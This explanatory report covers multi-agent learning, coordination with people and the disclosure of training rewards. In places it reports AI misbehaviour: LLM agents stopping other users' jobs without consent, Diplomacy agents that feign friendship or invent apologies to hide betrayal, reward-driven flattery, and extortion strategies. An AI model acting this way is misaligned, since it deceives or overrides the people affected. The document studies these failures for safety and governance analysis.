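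The causes differed between settings. As teams sharing the budget grew from four agents to 16, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a score for the whole group can reward behaviour that its individual members would object to.

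Which fixes worked also depended on the setting. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call raised the Opus 5 team's score from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's. For the personal assistants, the researchers reran the team attempts that had failed. A rule that blocked payment until the paying agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failures, compared with 46% when the attempts were rerun without changes. Putting one agent in charge of payment did no better than rerunning them without changes.

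The coordinator sees every request in one place, which gives it an advantage regardless of whether the separate agents are selfish. Paliskara and colleagues' comparison is therefore good evidence about how to organise such systems but weaker evidence that the agents are selfish. The computing score adds up everyone's completed work, weighted by priorities that the researchers assigned, and those weights are another choice about how much each user counts.

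Identical agents can fail even when they share a goal. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to spread themselves across options to complete eight jobs. Groups of OpenAI's Sol completed 6.0 jobs on average. Giving each agent a different number in its prompt raised the average to 7.25, but giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.1. Like the robots with the tunnel, copies of one model need something that makes them choose differently. People already differ from one another, which may be why they spread across roads better than AI agents did after a shared warning in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026).

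### Which effects depend on reward training

The agents in Gathering and in Calvano and colleagues' markets started with no knowledge and learned from reward in those environments, so their aggression and punishments are effects of reinforcement learning in the strict sense. The language-model agents had fixed parameters. They received their goals in a prompt and adapted by reading what had happened, which is control feedback, not behavioural feedback. High prices, idle team members and neglected safety checks can therefore appear without reward training on the task.

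Earlier training may still have contributed. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that agents stay within their assigned tasks because developers train them to follow specifications closely. This is sensible for one agent but risky in a team when no agent's specification covers the whole job. Neither team experiment compared models before and after reinforcement learning, so neither shows how much of the behaviour came from it.

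That division may not last. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that developers will stop relying on prompts and train agents jointly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says that exchanges between agents could outnumber those that involve people. If developers train agents together on reward, the problems of moving targets and learned punishment would also apply to language models.

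### Rewarding agents for the group's results

Giving every agent the group's total as its reward, which is the same as setting $w$ to 1, removes the conflict but makes credit assignment harder. Suppose each agent's job is worth one point and succeeds half the time. With two agents, chance variation in the other agent's results moves the total by about half a point. With 101 agents, chance variation in the others' results moves it by about 5 points, so an agent needs roughly 100 times as many attempts to detect the effect of its own work. An idle agent is also rewarded for whatever the others achieve.

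A *difference reward* subtracts what the group would have achieved without the agent:

$$D_i = G(a) - G(a_{-i}, c_i).$$

Here $G(a)$ is the group's result when the agents take the actions $a$, and $G(a_{-i}, c_i)$ is what the result would have been if agent $i$ had taken a default action $c_i$, such as doing nothing, while the others acted as before. The others' luck affects both results, so it mostly cancels out. But someone has to calculate the second result, which is easy in a simulator and difficult in a company. The method also doesn't help the robots with the table, because a robot that lifts alone still gets a worse result than one that does nothing.

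Another approach penalises inequality. If an agent loses $\beta$ points for every point it is ahead of the other, then defecting against a cooperator earns $5 - 5\beta$, which is less than the 3 from cooperating when $\beta > 0.4$. Cooperating with a defector still earns at most 0, against 1 for defecting, so this agent is harder to exploit than one with a large $w$. But mutual defection is also equal, so two such agents that start out defecting have no reason to stop.

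Agents can also pay each other to cooperate. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) develops this idea for agents that are still learning. In a prisoner's dilemma where an agent can gain at most 2 by defecting, a payment of 3 for each act of cooperation is enough. If all the payoffs double, that gain becomes 4 and the same payment is too small. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) addresses this problem. The agent that pays must also end up better off, or it will stop paying.

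### Anticipating how others learn

An agent can instead take account of how its behaviour will change the other agent's next policy. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the two agents' parameters, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected returns. The first agent then chooses $\theta_1$ to maximise

$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the other's learning step. The second argument is the other agent's policy after it has learned from meeting the first. An ordinary learner asks how to do well against today's opponent, and this one also gives weight to the opponent it is helping to create. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma it can discover that returning cooperation for cooperation teaches the other to cooperate.

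The calculation requires the other agent's reward and learning rule, which a competitor will not usually share. It also treats the other agent as a simple learner, so if both agents anticipate each other, both predictions are wrong. Adding further layers of anticipation repeats the error at a higher level.

When the prediction is right, the agent may use it to extort the other agent instead of cooperating. Suppose it defects in one round out of four, cooperates in the rest, and defects forever if the other ever retaliates. A patient opponent that accepts this averages 2.25 per round, more than the 1 it would get from endless defection. The extortioner averages 3.5, more than the 3 from honest cooperation. Two sellers that predict each other well could also use the method to teach each other not to undercut, at their customers' expense.

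## Why agents trained without people can fail to work with them

Agents with no conflict of interest still have to settle on a way of working together. A *convention* is one of several workable ways to coordinate, such as driving on the left or driving on the right. Either side is fine as long as everyone chooses the same one, so an agent has to find out which side other drivers use and can't work it out by studying the road.

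Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and both drivers get the same reward:

| | Other car keeps left | Other car keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

If the other car keeps left with probability $p$, keeping left earns $p$ on average and keeping right earns $1-p$. Two agents that learn together therefore move towards whichever side they happened to favour at the start. Some training runs end with both agents on the left and others with both on the right, and the agents earn the full reward of 1 either way. But when an agent from a left-hand run meets one from a right-hand run, both earn 0 every time, a failure that doesn't show up in their training scores.

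The failure comes from *self-play*, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. The copies share its conventions, so the agent never learns during training that people might have different ones.

### Why self-play works for Go

In a two-player game with opposed rewards, such as Go, self-play needs no knowledge of human habits, because it approaches a policy that guarantees a minimum expected result against any opponent, and an opponent's mistakes can only improve that result. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake can greatly reduce the agent's reward. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) compare two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, the agent chooses an option that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it chooses the option worth 8 points if both play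 perfectly, but it gets 1, the lowest score available, when the human makes a mistake.

Go programs could also discard human habits freely. Dharna and colleagues recount how AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. A Go player can adopt a better opening without anyone else's agreement, but a driver who switches to the other side of the road is likely to crash unless other drivers switch too.

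Whether players need to cooperate matters more than how many there are. The program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, where players gain little by cooperating.

### Cooking with strangers

Carroll and colleagues tested self-play in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it for a shared reward of 20. The researchers trained some agents by self-play, some in a varied population of agents, and some alongside a model that imitated people. They built that model from about 16 recorded games per kitchen.

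The two kinds of agent trained without people did very well with their own partners and much worse with a separate model that imitated human play. In a study with 60 people, the agents trained with the human model scored higher than both other kinds in three of five kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. In one ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents acted as if everyone would walk in a particular direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. People learned to work around such habits, which may be why the differences between agents were smaller than in simulation.

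Conventions may explain less of these results than first appeared. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) added situations to training that an unfamiliar partner might create, and found that a lack of such situations explained most failures with new partners. For example, an agent may never have seen a partner use a pot that its copies always ignored. In that case it needs more varied practice, not knowledge of people. Carroll and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it unlikely.

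Both problems probably play a part. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent trained with partners that followed many conventions. In tests with 25 human players, it scored higher on average in the ring-shaped kitchen than people did with an expert human partner. About 47% of the situations it encountered there clearly matched one convention. For the rest, the benefit may have come from broader practice.

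### Private codes in Hanabi

The card game *Hanabi* is a clearer example. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and must play the cards in order by giving each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank. A hint can also carry an extra meaning if the partner knows the code.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained self-play agents that averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, but 2.52 with partners trained separately by the same method. One agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

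Their remedy, *other-play*, trains an agent to do well with a copy whose labels have been shuffled. It looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

where $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy, $J$ is their expected return, and $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged, such as swapping red and blue.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pick a lever and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine because they pay more, but two agents trained separately will match only about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. Under other-play, an agent cannot rely on its partner to choose the same one of nine identical levers, so it picks the tenth and scores 0.9 every time.

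In Hanabi, other-play raised agents' average score with separately trained partners from 2.52 to 15.32, and adding an extra training task raised it to 22.07. Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two agents.

| Agent | Average score with people | Games lost before the end |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 9.15 | 85% |
| Other-play | 15.75 | 45% |

Unlike the self-play agents that failed with every unfamiliar partner, this one averaged 20.99 with agents trained the same way from different random starts, but it still lost most of its games with people. Good scores among an engineer's own agents are therefore weak evidence that people will understand them.

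An agent trained with other-play cannot learn which side of the road to use, because nothing in the road game distinguishes left from right. Every policy averages 0.5 once the two are shuffled. Other-play avoids arbitrary conventions where it can, but an agent needs information about people to learn which ones they have already adopted. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, still described coordination with people as an open problem. They released 3,079 human Hanabi games so that others could test how much an agent can learn from a small amount of human play.

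### Diplomacy with and without human habits

*Diplomacy* mixes cooperation with competition. Seven players fight for control of Europe, and only one can win outright, but hardly anyone gets far without allies. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time, and one player's army can support another's attack only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to guess what a potential ally will do.

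Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, it averaged 87% against top human players over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. But an agent trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 90% of the time, so self-play had only approximated the unbeatable policy even in the two-player version.

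The seven-player game was different. The researchers placed one agent among six copies of another, so equally strong agents would each average 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier agent built on records of human games. The "human-start" agent began with human play and then improved through reinforcement learning.

| One agent | Six opponents | Average score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
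| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-start agent | 2.2% |

DORA plays strongly when the other players share its habits, but badly even against another DORA that learned different ones. The human-start agent does just as badly among DORAs. It does far better among SearchBots because its habits resemble theirs, and people's habits matter most for an agent meant to play with people.

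Starting from human play isn't always enough, because further training can erase it. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by keeping its agent, Diplodocus, close to human play throughout training. It uses the KL penalty described earlier, with a model that imitates people as the reference and $\lambda$ as the weight on the penalty.

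In the road game, a weak penalty can leave agents stuck in the wrong convention. Suppose people keep left 90% of the time. If the agent's partner always keeps right, the best policy multiplies the human odds of 9 to 1 by $e^{-1/\lambda}$. At $\lambda = 1$ the agent still favours left by about 3.3 to 1, so two copies cannot settle on the right. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a weaker penalty, the odds of keeping left fall to about 1 to 2,400, and a pair that started on the right would stay there.

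Diplodocus models other players as staying close to human habits to varying degrees, but applies only a small penalty when its own final choice of move departs from those habits. This lets it predict people without copying their mistakes. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had one agent and six humans. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, while DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd of 43. An agent trained to respond to simple imitations of people averaged 23%, but with 50 games per agent, this is too close to Diplodocus's scores to show which is better.

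In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate in writing, so the convention that agents must share with people is a whole language. Two agents that invent a language from scratch have no reason to arrive at English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes Meta's Cicero, which learned to write from the messages in more than 40,000 human games. Its planning used reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from human behaviour. In 2022 it played 40 games in an online league, scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

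### Practising on simulated users

Language models learn English and a great deal about manners in pretraining, so their self-play starts from human conventions. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained models on their own successful negotiations with copies of themselves. The models' scores rose 14 to 17 times with copies and 2.5 to 6 times with people. Some of the improvement carried over to people, but much of it depended on having a familiar partner.

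To train an assistant over whole conversations, developers need someone for it to talk to. Real people are expensive, and a half-trained model might harm them, so developers often use another language model to play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, rarely expressed annoyance and adapted to the agent's mistakes instead of objecting as people would. This made the agent look more successful than it was with people. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another.

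In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of simulated user affects the assistant trained with it. They trained copies of one small model by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to act like a person. Another was the same underlying model fine-tuned on what people wrote in real chatbot conversations. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

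| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing model, against the untrained assistant | 50.6% |
| Trained with the model of real users, against the untrained assistant | 58.1% |
| Trained with the model of real users, against trained with the role-playing model | 57.3% |

Training with the role-playing model raised the assistant's reward with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but had no detectable benefit for people. The same assistant scored only 72.9 with the simulator fitted to real users. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator scored 82.5 with it and 88.7 with the role-playing model, which was not used in its training.

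In a separate test on real requests, the benefit of realistic simulated users was largest for creative writing. It was not statistically significant for mathematics or programming, where a correct answer doesn't depend much on the user's habits. Using a larger model as the simulator helped only when the researchers had fitted it to real users.

Other work partly supports fitting simulators to people. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that models trained to write the user's side of a conversation matched people better than assistants told to play users. But in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service test, four models specialised in imitating people or users scored only 47 to 67 on the index, below the best general models. A simulator trained on casual chats may not predict how people behave when an airline refuses a refund.

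Meta has since trained a simulator on human conversations and 13 patterns of real user behaviour. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report that agents trained with this simulator did better with nine unfamiliar simulators than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. But as the Hanabi results showed, success with unfamiliar agents doesn't guarantee success with people. However, the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a 2025 project, UserRL, whose gains from practice with simulated users held up in human tests.

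### Norms that the reward leaves out

These experiments are relevant to the proposal that agents should learn mainly from their own experience. Human data carries norms as well as skills, and a reward may omit those norms. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked player who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent trained with a varied set of partners adds onions anyway, which ruins the soup. All its training partners had pursued the game's reward, so none had shown it that a person might care about something else.

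Agents trained without people can learn some driving norms but miss others. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), agents trained without human driving data almost always turned from the correct lane and got through test intersections without collisions, but they ignored stop signs and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. Avoiding a collision is useful whatever other drivers believe, while a stop sign matters largely because they expect people to obey it. An agent surrounded by accommodating copies of itself therefore loses little by driving through one.

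A little human data may be enough to correct this. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, added 30 minutes of human driving to self-play, about 2,500 times less than comparable imitation methods use. The resulting agents coordinated with recorded human drivers they had not trained on. Recorded drivers can't react to the agent, so this test is easier than real traffic. *SPACeR* (2025) instead uses a model of human driving to supply part of the reward.

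Supporters of learning from experience can reply that an agent's experience would include people. On a road where everyone else keeps left, an agent that tries the right gets a reward of 0 and soon switches. DORA and the Hanabi agents failed because they trained without people, so their failure doesn't show that learning among people would fail. Silver and Sutton's agents would spend months with their users and could learn each person's habits as well as general customs, much as someone who moves to another country does.

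But people would suffer from the agent's mistakes, and rare harms are hard to learn from. Suppose driving through a certain stop sign causes a crash once in 2,000 times. An agent could do it 100 times and have a 95% chance of never crashing, so it would mostly learn that stopping wastes time. It could instead learn the norm from recordings of 100 drivers who all stopped, without putting anyone at risk.

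People also adapt to agents, which can hide the fact that an agent is breaking a norm. The human players in Overcooked learned to step aside for an agent that never gave way. If that agent had kept learning from them, it would have learned that pushing ahead worked. If enough agents on the roads behaved this way, people might change their habits to suit them, whether or not they liked the result.

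Human data includes bad habits, such as speeding, and staying close to it can keep an agent from finding better behavior. Training on human data also doesn't make an agent trustworthy. Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop Cicero, described a game against Diplodocus to Dharna and colleagues. The agent repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units when this had no tactical use, which experienced players read as an offer of friendship. Once Zijlstra had lowered his guard, it launched a crippling attack.

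Cicero rarely lied about its plans, because its designers had tied its messages to the moves it planned to make. A filter then blocked honest messages that would hurt its position, so Cicero often went silent when it was about to do something an ally would dislike. On the next turn it would apologise for not having seen the ally's message in time, probably because people in its training data often said so after a silence. Its training to win had turned a human norm for repairing trust into a way to get away with betrayal, and the excuse usually worked the first time.

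## Who sets the reward and who can inspect it

Researchers at Meta decided how far Cicero could depart from human play and which of its messages to block. The players who received its messages had no part in those decisions. In commercial systems, more people make these choices, but few of them see everything the system is rewarded for.

### Who makes the choices

Laboratory staff usually decide which tasks to train on, which rewards to combine and how much weight each reward gets. Changing a single weight can greatly affect a model's behavior. In Meta's experiment with heart emojis, a larger weight on hearts produced a chatbot that kept saying goodbye.

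Laboratories also buy training environments from outside companies, such as Mechanize and Surge AI, which build both the tasks and the programs that grade them. Whoever writes the tests for a programming task decides what counts as finished and whether readable code increases the reward.

Hired raters supply the judgements for RLHF, but the company training the model writes their instructions. OpenAI says about 40 contractors did this work for InstructGPT.

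Users can contribute to the reward by pressing a button. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes this for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 and planned to improve with users' ratings. According to Meta's figures, users gave a thumbs-up to about 4% of the largest version's messages and flagged roughly 1% as off-topic. Hired raters who judged a sample of messages agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. For a smaller version, the hired raters complained more often that a reply was off-topic, while users complained more often that it was rude. Meta also used a program to identify hostile users and leave their feedback out of the training data, so the program's designers helped decide whose ratings counted.

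### Four design choices and their risks

The reward is only one of the choices that determine what an agent learns. In their white paper on public policy, Gilbert and colleagues identify four choices and a risk associated with each.

One design choice is how far ahead the agent plans. A self-driving car with a very short horizon may brake hard just before every stop sign, which wears out the brakes and alarms other drivers. With a very long horizon, it may drive very slowly to save fuel or prepare for congestion miles away. Planning further ahead also often requires data about more people in more roles. For example, a recommender that plans for the satisfaction of video makers as well as viewers has to track both. This creates a risk of *inappropriate flow*, in which information passes between people or institutions that would normally keep it apart.

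Choosing what to reward carries the risk of reward hacking. Designers can investigate this risk with an *ablation study*, in which they remove one part of the reward, retrain the agent and see how its behaviour changes. Several workable rewards may remain, each reflecting a different idea of the job. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing agent. A designer can reward some measure of a clean dish, which is like inventing a dishwasher, and people may then rearrange the kitchen around the machine. Or the designer can give the agent constant feedback, as one would teach a child, and leave the kitchen as it is.

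Designers also choose what the agent can observe, and leaving information out makes learning easier. At a four-way stop, a car could track only its distance from other vehicles and ignore pedestrians' eyes, drivers' hand signals and horns. The white paper calls the risk *regulatory capture*, a term that usually means an agency has come to serve the industry it oversees. If one company's fleet dominates a city, officials have a reason to redesign the streets around the signals its cars can read. Something similar happened when cars first spread and pedestrians largely gave up the streets to them. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, then on the board of a self-driving company, suggested asking people to be "lawful and considerate" instead of building AI that could cope with someone on a pogo stick.

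The fourth choice is which other agents the system trains with. Its risk is *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop working as a means of control once others respond to it strategically. Training agents together should help them anticipate one another, but they may also react faster than any regulator can. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms responded to one another and briefly erased about a trillion dollars in market value. Gilbert and colleagues want designers to show that joint training works better than simpler methods and that losses cannot spread beyond a set limit, and to state which simulated environments they used for testing. They concede that current theory is not enough to fully document how agents will adapt to one another's policies.

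The choices and risks don't match one to one. The choice of horizon can cause reward hacking as easily as the choice of reward can. In the invented video app, a longer horizon replaced documentaries with clickbait, although the reward stayed the same. Still, a company could publish its exact reward function without disclosing the other three choices on the list.

### What a Reward Report contains

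Gilbert and colleagues proposed a six-section document called a *Reward Report* to record all of these choices. It complements existing model cards, which describe trained models, and datasheets, which describe datasets. A Reward Report describes what a system optimises and why. The system's owners start the report before release and revise it for as long as the system is in use.

| Section | Questions it answers |
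|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and how can people contact them? |
| Optimisation intent | What does the reward measure? What do the owners monitor but not reward? How has it failed before? |
| Institutional interface | Whom does the system affect, and how can they contest its decisions? |
| Implementation | What are the reward formula, the observations, the horizon and the sources of data? |
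| Evaluation | How did the designers test the system, and how well do those tests predict real use? |
| Maintenance | When will the owners revise the report, what events would make them do so sooner, and what has changed? |

The designers should also record the alternatives they rejected. The last section matters most because a system's effects can change after release. A company may replace the model behind a website without changing the website itself, and even a model with fixed parameters can have new effects as people find new uses for it.

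The paper illustrates this with an imaginary deployment of Project Flow, a real research tool for controlling traffic. A central agent recommends speeds and lanes to self-driving cars near a California motorway exit, in order to prevent waves of stop-and-go traffic. Its reward at each moment is

$$r = v_{\text{des}} - |v_{\text{des}} - v| - 0.1\sum_i \max(1 - h_i,\, 0),$$

where $v$ is the speed of the traffic, $v_{\text{des}}$ is the desired speed of 25 metres per second, and $h_i$ is the gap in seconds between car $i$ and the vehicle in front. A collision ends the simulation and so cuts off all later reward.

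A published formula lets outsiders check the trade-offs. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and one car follows half a second too closely, the reward is $25 - 5 - 0.05 = 19.95$. Closing the gap from half a second to almost nothing lowers the reward by another 0.05, as much as slowing the traffic by 0.05 metres per second. A city engineer might well ask whether the penalty for tailgating should be so small. The formula also has no term for different kinds of vehicle or for what happens on nearby streets.

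The imaginary log shows why that omission matters:

- In January 2021 the system goes into use. California's transport department agrees to review it with the cities of Oakland and Berkeley every six weeks.
- In February it performs worse than the simulation predicted. The engineers extend the stretch of road it plans over from 500 to 800 metres.
- In April officials notice that it holds back diesel vehicles. They start to monitor this but leave the reward alone, because there have been no more accidents and drivers haven't complained.
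- In May the number of diesel vehicles using the exit has fallen sharply.
- In June residents of neighbouring Emeryville complain about diesel vehicles on their streets. Officials consult the log, trace the problem to the system and set up a task force.

The log helps officials find the cause of the harm but doesn't prevent it, and they could have investigated ten weeks earlier. Emeryville also had no seat at the regular meetings. A report is useful only if someone with the power to change the system reads it, and whoever writes it may not think to invite the people the system affects.

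### Whether anyone has adopted it

The report on BlenderBot 3, which Gilbert and colleagues wrote with help from Meta's team, is the closest thing to adoption. It showed that Meta had not said publicly how often it would retrain the chatbot, and that nobody had specified what kind of controversy would lead to a review. As of January 2023, the log recorded no updates to the chatbot.

The paper also uses the published history of MovieLens, a film recommender that the University of Minnesota has run since 1997, to reconstruct a report for it. The authors set up a public collection that others could add to, but no major AI company is known to publish Reward Reports on its main products.

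The law may give companies a reason not to write these reports. The white paper proposed that they serve as "design receipts" in court. Under negligence law, a claimant must show that the designer could have foreseen and prevented the harm, and a report that had already listed the failure would help to prove it. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise writing down as little as possible. This incentive is weaker under strict liability, where a producer pays for harm whether or not it was careless, and it would also weaken if courts treated missing records as a sign of carelessness.

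### What developers disclose instead

AI companies now publish a good deal about how they want their models to behave, including OpenAI's *Model Spec*, first published in 2024, and a new constitution for Claude, which Anthropic published in January 2026. Both documents explain how the model should handle conflicts, such as one between a user's request and somebody else's safety. The companies use these documents in training, so they show part of what the reward is meant to encourage, but not how much of the reward depends on them or what happens when a rule conflicts with a score for finishing the task.

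System cards, which companies publish with new models, mostly report test results and describe training in general terms. Developers of open-weight models have sometimes disclosed more. DeepSeek explained how it scored R1-Zero's answers, and Xiaomi reported how it divided its reinforcement learning budget.

Companies sometimes disclose what a reward measures only after it has caused trouble. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4o's reward included user ratings after it had withdrawn an update that made the model flatter users. A public log of changes to the reward would have let outsiders ask about flattery when the update was released.

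Some companies have also consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles. In 2025 OpenAI compared its *Model Spec* with the views of more than 1,000 people from various countries and changed some passages.

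These exercises gave people outside the companies some influence over the principles, but company staff still decided how to use the answers. In the 2023 exercise, staff merged similar statements and rewrote them for use in training. Such editing can change the outcome, just as removing duplicates can change which answer wins a vote. Neither exercise asked people to set the weights in a reward or to inspect the programs that grade an agent's work.

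### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act goes beyond voluntary disclosure by requiring companies that provide general-purpose models to document, among other things, "what the model is designed to optimise for". This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Article 53*, as consolidated in July 2026, requires providers to keep the documentation up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. A code of practice from the European Commission (2025) commits the companies that sign it to do the same.

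This documentation is not public. Providers only have to publish a summary of the content they used for training, and authorities must keep what they receive confidential, including trade secrets. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk.

The phrase about optimisation is also vague. One company could answer that its model is meant to be helpful and safe, while another could list every part of its reward with its weight, which would be far more useful to an inspector.

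Another part of the Act prohibits some kinds of manipulation, regardless of the reward that produced them. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the ban as covering "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must also impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator, explains in *Prohibited practices* that authorities must assess each case individually and that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. According to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, breaches can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its turnover, and a 2026 amendment added two more prohibitions that apply from 2 December.

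A chatbot that learned from ratings to encourage drug use, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations, might well cause enough harm to qualify. A video app that keeps someone watching for an extra hour probably would not. It is less clear how the word "purposefully" applies to a technique that emerged in training without anyone choosing it. The reference to effects means that a regulator need not prove that anyone wanted to distort behaviour. Records of the reward would also help, because they could show that a company knew its model was earning approval through deception, which would make it hard to call the result an accident.

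A system that falls outside the ban may still break other laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. For recommenders, the most relevant is the Digital Services Act of 2022. It requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to state in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommenders and why some count more than others. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling, assess the risks their recommenders pose to society, and explain the systems' design and logic to regulators on request.

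Disclosing a recommender's parameters does not necessarily reveal its objective. A platform can truthfully tell users that their viewing history and likes affect what they see without mentioning that it trains the recommender to maximise the minutes they watch over the next month. Regulators can ask about the objective, but an ordinary user reading the terms may never learn what it is.

### Whether the American audits cover rewards

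Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to have outside auditors assess whether these controls work. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

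The published commitments don't mention training rewards. An auditor could examine the rewards as part of checking how a company monitors training, but the accord doesn't require this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies neither a common auditor nor a single method of testing. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that it also has no legal force. An audit could therefore confirm that a company detects hacking attempts reliably but not examine whether its training reward encourages flattery.

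### Objections to disclosure

Companies can disclose useful information about a reward model, though some people doubt this because a learned reward cannot be read like a rule. Publishing the model's parameters, which may number in the billions, would not show an ordinary reader what it favours. But a company can say whose judgements it used, what instructions the raters had and how it weighted the reward model against other scores. OpenAI, for example, described the important change to GPT-4o's reward in a sentence. A company can also let inspectors submit pairs of answers and see which one scores higher.

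Even a perfectly clear reward doesn't determine what an agent will learn. When researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, it learned to run to the right, and publishing the full reward rule would not have revealed this. A Reward Report therefore also covers measures that are not part of the reward and any unexpected behaviour after release.

Disclosure may also help people game the system. MovieLens publishes its formula, in which 90% of a film's score comes from the user's predicted rating and 10% from the number of ratings the film has received in the past ten days. A studio could pay for many ratings, though this could add at most 0.1 through the popularity term, on a scale from 0 to 1. MovieLens is too small to be worth the effort, but a large video platform would be a much more tempting target.

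A further danger with language models is that the model itself will learn from what the company discloses. Højmark and colleagues changed models' behaviour by training them on invented documents about what a grader rewards. Accurate documents on the web could similarly affect later models pretrained on them.

This is a good reason to keep test questions and cheat detectors secret, but a weaker reason to hide the general objective. If a platform rewards something its users value, video makers who try to score well will mostly give users more of it. The objective is easiest to exploit when it is a poor proxy for what users value, which is also when the public has the most reason to know about it.

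Companies also have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, since a grader or training environment may have cost millions to develop. Under the AI Act, authorities receive the documentation in confidence, and an outside auditor could work under similar terms. However, confidential inspection does not let the public debate a choice of values. To allow that debate, a company could publish the kinds of feedback it rewards and roughly how much each counts, while keeping its code private. DeepSeek and Xiaomi have shown that developers can reveal much of their method, though both also release their models' weights and may have less to protect than a company that sells access to a closed model.

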